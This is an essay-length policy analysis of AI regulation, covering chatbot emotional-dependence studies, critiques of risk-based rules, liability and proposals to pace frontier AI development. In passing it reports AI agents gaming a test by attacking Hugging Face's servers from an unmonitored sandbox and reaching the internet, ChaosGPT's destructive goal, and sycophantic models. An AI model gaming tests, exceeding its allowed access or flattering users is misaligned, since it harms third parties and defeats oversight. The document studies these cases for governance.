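OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025. They ran classifiers over millions of conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and ran a four-week experiment with 981 people. Emotional conversations were rare overall but common among a small group of heavy users. In the experiment, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end.

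That finding does not establish that longer use makes people lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Users' tone generally became slightly more positive during these conversations. But Anthropic did not follow people over time, so it couldn't tell whether they became dependent.

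In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users, tiny percentages meant a lot of people:

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

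Such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose that one user in 2,000 is in crisis, and that a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. About half of its alarms would be false, so the reported figure would be about double the true one. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change its figures a lot. The figures also don't show whether chatbots cause these crises, because many people have suicidal thoughts for unrelated reasons, and some of them will turn to a chatbot for help.

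In January 2026, Anthropic came closer to measuring the harm itself by checking 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might be distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorting beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a far-fetched theory. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. This suggests that a company can't rely on complaints or low ratings to find the problem, which fits what happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

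The companies began to respond with product changes in 2025. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks in August. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued the company over his suicide, and OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. In October it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, seven months after its study with MIT and 26 months after Østergaard's warning. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, almost three years after the Italian order.

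Some of that delay was reasonable, since nobody knew in 2023 how common the problem was, and it still isn't clear. But ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 800 million by the time OpenAI added the test.

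## The argument that risk-based regulation cannot cover unforeseen harms

Some harms went unregulated for years while people were already warning about them, and slow legislators are the obvious explanation. Several critics of risk-based regulation have a more radical one: rules of this kind could never have covered certain harms, however fast legislators worked. Put together, their case is an argument with three premises:

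1. Risk-based rules attach duties only to harms or uses that somebody has specified beforehand.
2. Some grave harms from more capable AI cannot be specified beforehand.
3. Nothing else in the law reaches those harms in time.

So risk-based regulation leaves people unprotected against some grave harms.

No critic states the whole argument in this form, and each supports only part of it. The first two premises are enough to show that risk-based rules miss some harms, but that alone is a weak objection. Speed limits don't prevent burglary, and they don't need to, because other laws deal with it. To show that anyone is worse off, the argument also needs the claim that the rest of the law fails to cover the harms that risk-based rules miss.

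### Duties without a list

The AI Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses work as the critics describe. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute the problem to policymakers having developed many of their tools when an AI system did one task, which left assumptions from that time in the tools. A regulator can go through what might go wrong with a program that ranks job applicants, but nobody can do that for a model that also writes software and comforts grieving people.

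However, the premise isn't true of all risk-based rules. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and companies that sign the Code of Practice must look beyond the four risks it names. The EU's Digital Services Act is even more open-ended. It requires very large online platforms to identify "any systemic risks" from the design or use of their services (quoted in Kolt, 2024, *Algorithmic Black Swans*) and then reduce them. X is one of these platforms, so when Grok's pictures spread, the Commission could open a case without waiting for a new ban.

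Product-safety law could also cover AI systems that are not on the high-risk list. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, which discusses the AI Act as it stood in 2023, describes that law as a "safety net" under the bill, since authorities could recall a system that posed an unreasonable danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Officials can also interpret a definition broadly if it turns out to be too narrow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" suits finished AI systems better than the models inside them, so the Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. But the guidelines are not binding, and a company could dispute that reading.

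A critic can reply, with good reason, that open-ended duties only move the job of naming the harm from the legislator to a company or an official. A company that searches competently for foreseeable risks and misses one has still complied with the law.

Kaminski gives a reason to expect these searches to keep missing the same kinds of harm. Risk regulation works best on things people can count, and it is much easier to limit a toxic chemical to a certain level than to order a developer to make a system fair. Kaminski cites the American nuclear regulator, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. A company told to look for any danger will probably report the ones it can measure. OpenAI officially required a risk to be measurable before tracking it.

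The search also starts from the assumption that people will use the technology. NarxCare software scores American patients for their risk of abusing opioids. Such software has flagged cancer patients as "doctor shoppers" because they see several specialists. The usual response is to reduce such errors. Kaminski writes that few people seriously propose ending the monitoring programmes behind these scores, though there is no scientific evidence that the programmes reduce overdose deaths. A company looking for defects to fix is unlikely to conclude that nobody should use its product. Legislators sometimes do reach that conclusion, and the AI Act now bans ten practices outright, but they have to list the practices they ban.

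### Whose harms count

Fry borrows another objection from Julia Black, a scholar of regulation. Before people can call something a risk, they must decide that the outcome would be bad, and bad enough to matter more than other outcomes. A regulator can't calculate whether a loss of biodiversity is worse than a rise in poverty, because the two have no common unit. Even under the same EU food-safety rules, inspectors in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain scored risks in very different ways.

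Fry thinks such judgements mostly favour people who already have power. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned mostly pictures of Black women. The AI Act regulates software used to decide who gets a job, but it has no high-risk category for a search engine whose results can influence how employers judge an applicant's hair.

This is a fair criticism of how the list came about, but it weakens the claim that the missing harms can't be specified. Researchers had described the hairstyle results years before the Act, and its drafters could have included them. If values determine what gets left out, the remedy is to involve other people in writing the list.

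### Foreseeable in kind and foreseeable in detail

Howell makes the best case that some harms cannot be foreseen. Risk management developed alongside older software, which engineers could specify precisely. Generative models produce endlessly varied outputs, and people use them in companies, schools and families, which nobody fully understands either. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

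Kaminski adds that complex systems tend to produce many tiny events and a few enormous ones. If human heights followed the same pattern, most people would be very short and a few might be a hundred feet tall. A long record of small AI incidents may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the worst one.

Fry's example of an "unknown unknown" is less persuasive. A month after GPT-4 came out, a developer used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT, whose stated aim was to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some messages on social media. A machine that sets out to destroy humanity is one of the oldest and best-known dangers of AI. Only the details were unpredictable, and the argument depends heavily on how much detail a law needs.

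Courts have long dealt with this question. In a 1963 British case, Post Office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him badly. The explosion was a freak event, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child. A year later, the Court of Appeal rejected a similar claim. A factory worker had knocked a lid into a vat of molten liquid, and the lid reacted chemically and caused an eruption that burned a colleague. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. Both victims suffered burns, so the result depended on how broadly the judges defined the kind of accident.

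The same choice arises for the harms that AI has caused or might cause.

| Harm | What people had foreseen | What they had not | Could anyone have acted on the general description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | AI-made sexual images of real people | Which product, and when | Yes, with a ban or filters |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Agents that cheat on tests, and models that break into networks | Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company for clues about a scorer | Mostly. Monitoring every test would probably have caught it |
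| Emotional dependence on chatbots | People confiding in machines and growing attached to them | How many, and how badly | Yes, with tests and surveys |
| Gradual loss of human influence | The general process | When, where, or whether it will happen | Hardly. No single company could prevent it |

On this evidence, harms that nobody foresaw even in kind are rarer than the critics suggest. But the table is biased, because almost any harm can be fitted under an existing heading after it has happened. For example, when chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, they checked that the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. This made CFCs much safer than what most refrigerators then used. "Damage to the environment" was already a familiar kind of harm, but that did not lead anyone to ask what CFCs would do in the stratosphere.

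A better test of whether a harm was foreseeable is whether its description beforehand was narrow enough for someone to choose a safeguard. By that test, the ozone hole was unforeseeable in the 1930s and Grok's pictures were foreseeable in 2025. Some harms from future AI will probably be like the ozone hole, though nobody can prove this by giving an example. Some safeguards work without a precise description of the harm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack early. A person reading the alert would not have needed to guess beforehand what the agents were after.

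### Companies that adapt to the rules

Another view is that a rule may itself create the harm. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, imagines a regulator that tries to stop discrimination in hiring by classing hiring software as high-risk and requiring bias audits and human oversight. Employers respond by splitting one program into several. One filters applications, another recommends candidates, and a manager approves the result. Each part falls below the threshold for strict duties. Auditors find little wrong with any single part because the discrimination comes from the way the parts work together. The human oversight is nominal, since the manager sees only candidates whom the software has let through. Small firms that can't afford the paperwork leave the market, and the biggest firms gain.

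The AI Act has a similar gap. It exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but never if they profile people, as most hiring software does.

Paz's objection supports the first two premises together. Legislators write the list for companies as they are, and the companies then change because of it. Paz also claims that better risk models can't help, because the failure is "ontological" and not a lack of knowledge. On this view, risk comes from the way companies, users and regulators keep reacting to one another, so a system doesn't have a level of risk that somebody could measure more accurately.

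This conclusion doesn't follow, because a risk model can include how companies will react to a rule, just as a finance ministry estimates how many people will avoid a new tax. Paz proposes simulating the likely reactions before adopting a rule and monitoring what happens afterwards, but a simulation that correctly predicted the split hiring process would itself be a better risk model. Paz makes a good case for assessing whole decision processes instead of single programs. Doing so would greatly improve risk assessment, and the need for it doesn't show that risk assessment is impossible.

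Paz also offers no data. The hiring story is hypothetical, though Paz writes that it reflects a pattern people have seen repeatedly. One place researchers could look for evidence is just below a regulatory threshold. An unusual number of French firms have 49 employees, because many labour rules start at 50. If AI companies adapt as Paz expects, an unusual number of models should be trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The pattern would be hard to see yet, because so few models come near that level.

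Researchers could also test the argument in the hiring process itself. They have long sent employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then counted who gets an interview. They could do this in several countries before and after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If employers' paperwork improved but the gap in interviews stayed the same, Paz would be right that compliance can rise without the harm falling. To support the stronger claim about risk models, researchers would have to show that forecasts which allow for companies' reactions do no better than forecasts which ignore them, and nobody seems to have tried this.

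### What courts can reach

Liability is the obvious candidate for covering unlisted harms, because a company owes other people reasonable care whether or not a harm is on a list, and a court decides afterwards whether it took enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse an unmonitored test by showing that its rivals did not monitor theirs either. Kierans and colleagues think that voluntary standards, such as NIST's guide to managing AI risk, already carry some legal weight in this way.

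Lawsuits have addressed at least one harm before most regulators did. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had brought over her son's suicide (Homeland Security Newswire, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, 2026). Garcia could sue without waiting for legislators to list emotional dependence as a risk. A settlement leaves no ruling for other families to rely on, but other companies will have noticed it. Kaminski values this kind of feedback because regulators learn from court cases, and rules that aren't backed by lawsuits tend to go unchanged.

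Risk regulation can remove this protection. Kaminski cites a 2008 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device blocked injured patients' claims under state law. If Congress gave AI companies a similar shield in return for passing safety checks, people harmed in ways the checks missed would have no remedy in court.

Liability also has limits of its own, and they matter most for the harms at issue here.

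#### Nobody can show the cause

Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 people develop severe depression in a year, and that a chatbot raises the figure to 130 among its heavy users. The chatbot then causes 30 of the 130 cases, but nobody can tell which. Each claimant has about a 23% chance of being one of the 30. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the injury, so all 130 could lose even though the company harmed 30 of them.

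Companies can treat the workings of their systems as trade secrets, so victims of a cumulative harm may be unable to detect it, according to an article in Gizmodo. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make legal claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

AI agents will make the causes of harm harder to trace. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that hands out work to thousands of others, so that no person can easily reconstruct who decided what. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that Weinstock and two colleagues want to borrow from medieval English animal law, which treated dogs differently from foxes and wolves. They would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told people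 that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled, had a clear owner and did limited damage. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered is more like a fox. The scheme makes it clear whom to sue when a system has an owner, but when it has none, the scheme mainly makes it easier to see that there is nobody clear to sue.

#### Nobody can pay

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $50 million a year would prevent ten times its cost in expected damage, but shareholders would expect to lose money by paying for it.

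Insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers will cover. Since 1957, American law has dealt with this limit in nuclear power by capping the industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain. Victims get money quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap doesn't limit the damage itself. They still think a similar cap could encourage AI companies to document their safety work thoroughly. They also draw on another nuclear rule, which holds an operator liable for harm that intruders cause if its security was poor. Applied to AI, this rule would make a developer liable when criminals misuse a badly protected model, which is a good incentive if the developer can afford the damages.

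#### Money can't repair the loss

Kolt imagines attackers who find a flaw in AI systems that control aviation, use it to kill as many people as died on 11 September 2001, and set off a war. No payment could make up for that. Liability can still prevent some irreversible harms, because a company that fears a lawsuit may take more care. But this works only if the company can foresee the danger and expects to survive long enough to be sued.

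### Law built around interests

A legal scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire proposes that legislators "follow the harm". They would start from the interests people want the law to protect, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and derive duties from these for every kind of AI. Current American rules, such as the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 on intimate images, mostly deal with one technology at a time.

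A law that protects interests such as privacy and autonomy has an advantage because interests change much more slowly than products. Undressing tools violate privacy whether or not anyone has listed them, and the article names "unhealthy dependence" as a harm to autonomy. Under such a law, it would no longer matter much whether a companion chatbot reads emotions from a voice or from typed text.

But a company can't comply with a law that protects "autonomy" until somebody decides what autonomy requires. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* develops a similar approach, with compulsory harm assessments, individual rights over AI systems, and duties to disclose harms. A harm assessment is close to the risk assessment that companies already perform, and it also misses anything the assessors don't think of. So interest-based law would cover harms that fall between categories but would do little about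 harms that nobody has foreseen.

Risk-based regulation would also struggle with harms to a whole society. Kolt objects that the AI Act treats AI as a product safety issue for individual consumers, and that the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights addressed its principles to "you". But people as a group could lose their influence over the economy even if everyone's privacy remained intact.

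### Preparing for rare catastrophes

Kolt's own proposals are for harms that are rare, enormous and hard to predict. Regulators would try to anticipate these harms by testing leading models themselves, requiring disclosure from companies, and protecting whistleblowers. They would combine several kinds of safeguard. They would automate much of the checking, because people can't review millions of fast decisions. They would also try out new kinds of rule, drop those that fail, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

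The advice to combine safeguards is the most useful here, since it doesn't depend on knowing what will go wrong. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 1,000 attempts if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail for the same reason. Kolt therefore wants measures that don't share weaknesses, at different stages and under different regulators. For instance, chip makers and cloud providers could vet their customers, while developers limit what users can do with a model.

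The Hugging Face attack shows how safeguards can share a weakness. OpenAI trusted its sandbox and was not monitoring the model inside it, and both decisions appear to have come from underestimating what the model could do. A safeguard run by someone who had not underestimated the model might have worked.

Kolt also likes the idea of private auditors who compete for AI companies' business under government supervision. That seems riskier, because auditors whom the companies choose and pay may compete by being lenient, as many people accuse credit-rating agencies of having done before the 2008 crisis. Most of these proposals add to risk-based regulation instead of replacing it, which suggests that a defender of the method can accept much of the criticism.

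### The version that goes through

The argument fails as a claim about risk-based regulation in general, because open-ended duties exist and courts can reach some unlisted harms. A narrower version does better:

1. Risk-based rules prevent a harm only if somebody can describe it well enough beforehand to choose a safeguard, or if a general safeguard happens to stop it.
2. More capable AI will probably cause some grave harms that nobody describes that well in time and that general safeguards miss.
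3. Courts and insurers can't make up for this if the harm is untraceable, irreversible or too large for anyone to pay for.

The conclusion is that some grave harms will probably remain uncovered. The argument is weakest in its second premise, where the word "probably" is based on cases like CFCs and on how fast models are changing.

The alternatives to risk-based regulation have the same limit, so this version of the argument is no reason to abandon it. Howell prefers rules for particular uses, but those rules need a list of uses. Negligence law generally excuses a company that could not have foreseen the kind of harm it caused. To cover unforeseen harms, legislators would need measures that don't depend on describing the harm, such as precautionary limits on what companies may build or release.

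The argument also explains fewer of the gaps in regulation so far than its supporters tend to imply. People had described sexual deepfakes and emotional dependence long before legislators acted. They have also already described gradual loss of influence fairly fully, but regulation still does not cover it, mainly because no single company or agency could be made responsible for preventing it.

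## Acting before the evidence is complete

Precautionary limits on what companies may build have to start before anyone can show they are needed. This timing problem is older than AI. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car decided that the car's most serious drawback was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. David Collingridge used this example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) to describe the dilemma now named after him. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, towns and industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He thought leaded petrol was an example, because oil companies and car makers had designed refineries and engines around it.

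Collingridge advised decision makers who know little to prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. He did not conclude that they should try harder to predict.

AI researchers describe a similar problem as the evidence dilemma. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 independent experts, governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society open to serious harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it. The two reports are hardly independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first and co-chairs the UN panel.

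This dilemma is in one respect worse than Collingridge's, because AI changes so quickly. Cars changed little enough for evidence about them to accumulate over decades, but UN India's *AI explained* warns that AI may have changed before there is enough evidence. RAND's exercise on biological attacks was out of date within about two years. But companies can also change a model on their own servers much faster than a city can move its roads. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, though, and people's habits are also slow to change.

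### A simple rule for acting early

The obvious rule is to act early if

probability of the harm × loss avoided > cost of acting

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI agent will do $50 billion of damage. A safeguard that would prevent all of this damage costs $4 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the government should require the safeguard.

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but the government could also wait a year for a study. To keep the sums simple, we assume the study is free and always right.

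| What the government does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never requires the safeguard | 20% × $50bn = $10bn |
| Requires it now | $4bn |
| Waits, and no harm can happen before the study ends | 20% × $4bn = $0.8bn |
| Waits, but a dangerous agent has a 50% chance of doing its damage first | 20% × (50% × $50bn + 50% × $4bn) = $5.4bn |
| Waits, and no harm happens first, but the safeguard now costs $30bn | 20% × $30bn = $6bn |

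The third row is the best argument for waiting. The government has an 80% chance of never having to buy the safeguard, and it finds out before it has to decide. The fourth row adds irreversible damage. With these figures, waiting becomes the worse choice once a dangerous agent has more than about a 35% chance of doing its damage first. If putting everything right cost $10 billion in total, the cost in that row would fall to $1.4 billion and waiting would again be the better choice. The last row is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because businesses come to rely on the agent while the government is studying it.

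In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be undone, such as flooding a valley for a dam, and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. In AI this can support either acting now or waiting, depending on who waits. If a regulator waits while a company publishes a model's weights, the release can't be undone. If the company waits while the regulator studies the model, the weights can still be published or withheld, but patients and customers miss any benefits the model would have brought them in the meantime.

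All of this requires estimating a probability. For many AI harms, the range of reasonable estimates is so wide that the rule would support either decision, and the calculation leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of. So people have looked for ways to act that depend less on these estimates.

### Precaution

Governments adopted the weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration at a UN conference in 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people disagree with that, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The strong form requires whoever wants to introduce something risky to show first that it is safe. Medicines regulators come close to requiring this, and so does MIRI when it demands that developers justify their assumptions or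 halt.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that doing nothing has risks too, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option, including the cautious one. The rule seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A hospital that refuses an AI scan reader until someone proves it harmless will avoid the program's mistakes, but some of its patients may die of tumours that the program would have found. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a personal example of the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

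Defenders of precaution can reply that delaying a medicine does harm only until it arrives, whereas a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepted special precautions against catastrophes. This is a sound reason to give the worst outcomes more weight, but policymakers still need to consider how likely those outcomes are, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify any precaution.

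Neither form deals well with harms that nobody has identified. The weak form applies only to identified threats. The strong form covers unidentified harms too, but it would require developers to prove that every new model has no unknown dangers, which no developer can do for a general-purpose model.

### Promises that depend on a test

A conditional commitment is a promise or rule of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, it will not release the model until its filters have withstood a month of attacks by experts. This is an attempt to reach the third row of the table. Nobody pays for the safeguard until a test shows that it is needed, but the test has to come before the harm, and the safeguard has to be ready.

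In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, defends publishing such commitments before they are rigorous, because research good enough to support mature rules could easily take decades. He suggests that companies treat their commitments like the first version of a product, testing them and fixing what goes wrong. On this view, critics should complain less about missing justifications and ask more often whether a company revises its framework and settles the open questions it has listed.

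Somebody has to think of condition X before a company can test for it. Companies can test whether a model helps with pathogens because biologists described that danger years ago, but in 2025 nobody had a test for hundreds of agents attacking a third party's servers to get a higher score from a scoring program. Karnofsky would presumably add the new condition after a small first incident, but the first incident may not be small.

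Revision can also weaken a commitment, since the company bound by it usually does the revising. When revising their policies, OpenAI dropped its persuasion thresholds and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training. So frequent revision is a poor measure of quality unless outsiders also check whether the changes strengthen or weaken the commitments.

A better reply is to make the condition more general, such as "If we can no longer tell what our models are doing, we stop." This condition doesn't specify a particular harm, and it would have applied to the tests that OpenAI was not monitoring in July.

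### Rules that change as people learn

Legislators can plan for revision by giving a rule an expiry date, ordering a regular review, or letting an agency adjust a numerical limit without a new vote, as the EU did with its computing threshold. They can also make companies produce the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says policymakers can help scientists by requiring frontier developers to report more. Similarly, AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats reducing uncertainty as a main aim of policy. A reporting duty burdens companies less than a ban, and it is useful even if the danger turns out not to exist.

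Adaptive rules work only if the people in charge of them learn fast enough. On METR's latest trend, the length of the tasks that models can complete increases about tenfold between yearly reviews. The United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but hardly anyone measures whether they work, so regulators have little evidence to learn from.

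One remedy is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it an excellent commitment but reports that the access has fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. Mowshowitz also suspects that a determined company could game any rule for risk reports.

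What happens when the regulator is late may matter more. A slow agency leaves people unprotected if a restriction ends automatically unless officials renew it, and holds up useful products if the restriction stays until officials lift it. Automatic expiry is probably better for harms that people can reverse, and keeping the restriction until officials lift it is probably better for harms they can't.

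### Making society harder to hurt

The responses so far try to control the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this will get harder because training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Rules that cover every capable developer would eventually have to cover individual citizens. Restrictions on models also block good uses, as when a filter meant to stop bioterrorists stops a virology student.

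Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, which means reducing the damage from an AI capability that people already have. They divide the path to harm into stages: development of a model, its spread, its use, a first harm, and the wider impact. Society can step in at each of the last three. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files.

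| Stage | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Avoid | Make it harder to find staff names and contact details |
| First harm | Defend | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Wider impact | Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust what was stolen |

Every measure in the table addresses a threat that somebody has described, but the later a measure comes in the chain, the less its designers need to know about the cause. A hospital's emergency generator works whether an AI agent or a storm caused the power failure. Paper backups, staff who can still do the job by hand, and emergency funds are also useful whatever the cause. "Resilience", Bernardi and colleagues' term for society's capacity to adapt, is the part of their proposal that can help against harms nobody has described.

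Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't think society can rely on making the models safe or keeping them from spreading. For a comparison with climate policy, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation gets 27% of climate finance.

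Resilience may fail against the worst harms. A generator can keep a hospital running for days, but no reserve can replace most of the doctors if a pandemic kills them. If people slowly lose their influence over the economy and the state, they also lose the means of adapting. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten human existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

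Supporters of resilience reply that society will need these defences anyway, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, which seems right. But training staff or replacing old hospital software takes years, so even supporters of resilience have a reason to want more time.

### Slowing down at set points

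In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is useful even before we know whether slowing down will be necessary.

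On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for frontier developers. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait is meant to stop models from building ever better successors faster than people can follow. A qualified agency could lengthen it, and safety work would be exempt. The agency could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the essay suggests no values for these thresholds.

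Anthropic itself will wait 14 days as an experiment, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

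OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before its models cross an agreed level, a company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough. At the first level, the main question would be whether the developer can still reliably monitor what its models do. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it mentions the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

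OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a better score of 4. The measure is attractive for governing unforeseen harms because it falls as a model's general ability improves, and nobody has to specify what that ability might be used for. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It presumably misses gains from better tools too. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would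 enforce the limits.

### How much time these measures would gain

The AI Futures Project ran the measures through its model of AI progress. The results are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
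| A 60–90-day wait from January 2027, covering every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week waiting period is projected to cause a net delay of only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its staff should have better methods, which will improve the model they train. Lifland thinks the projection is slightly too low. The group isn't a neutral judge of small measures, since it favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating a long international slowdown, but it welcomes the waiting period and would make it longer.

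The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as believing in September that "even an extra year or two", if companies used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's figures, the waiting period alone would gain only about two months before AI automates AI research, less than the three months Parliament and the Council have to object when the Commission adds a high-risk use to the AI Act. The thresholds might gain more time, but nobody can estimate how much until someone proposes values for them.

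Amodei still opposes a full pause, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but object when the goal is to preserve the status quo. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

### Whether time helps against harms nobody has named

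A waiting period is one of the few measures that could work against unforeseen harms, because it doesn't depend on a list of known ones. Some of the work done during the wait doesn't need a list either. For example, Anthropic's staff could fix 18,000 security problems without knowing who might have exploited them, or for what. The proposed wait restricts only the use of a model for capabilities research, so a company could still sell the model, and the public would have two or three months' experience with it before the company used it to help build the next one.

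People also have to notice what happens in that time. OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the tests went on. Extra weeks would probably not have helped unless somebody had been responsible for working out what the messages meant. Slow harms take far longer than weeks to detect. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests 26 months after Østergaard's warning, and chemists took over forty years to discover what CFCs could do to the ozone layer. And if the next model can do something new, people can't learn everything about it by studying the current one for longer.

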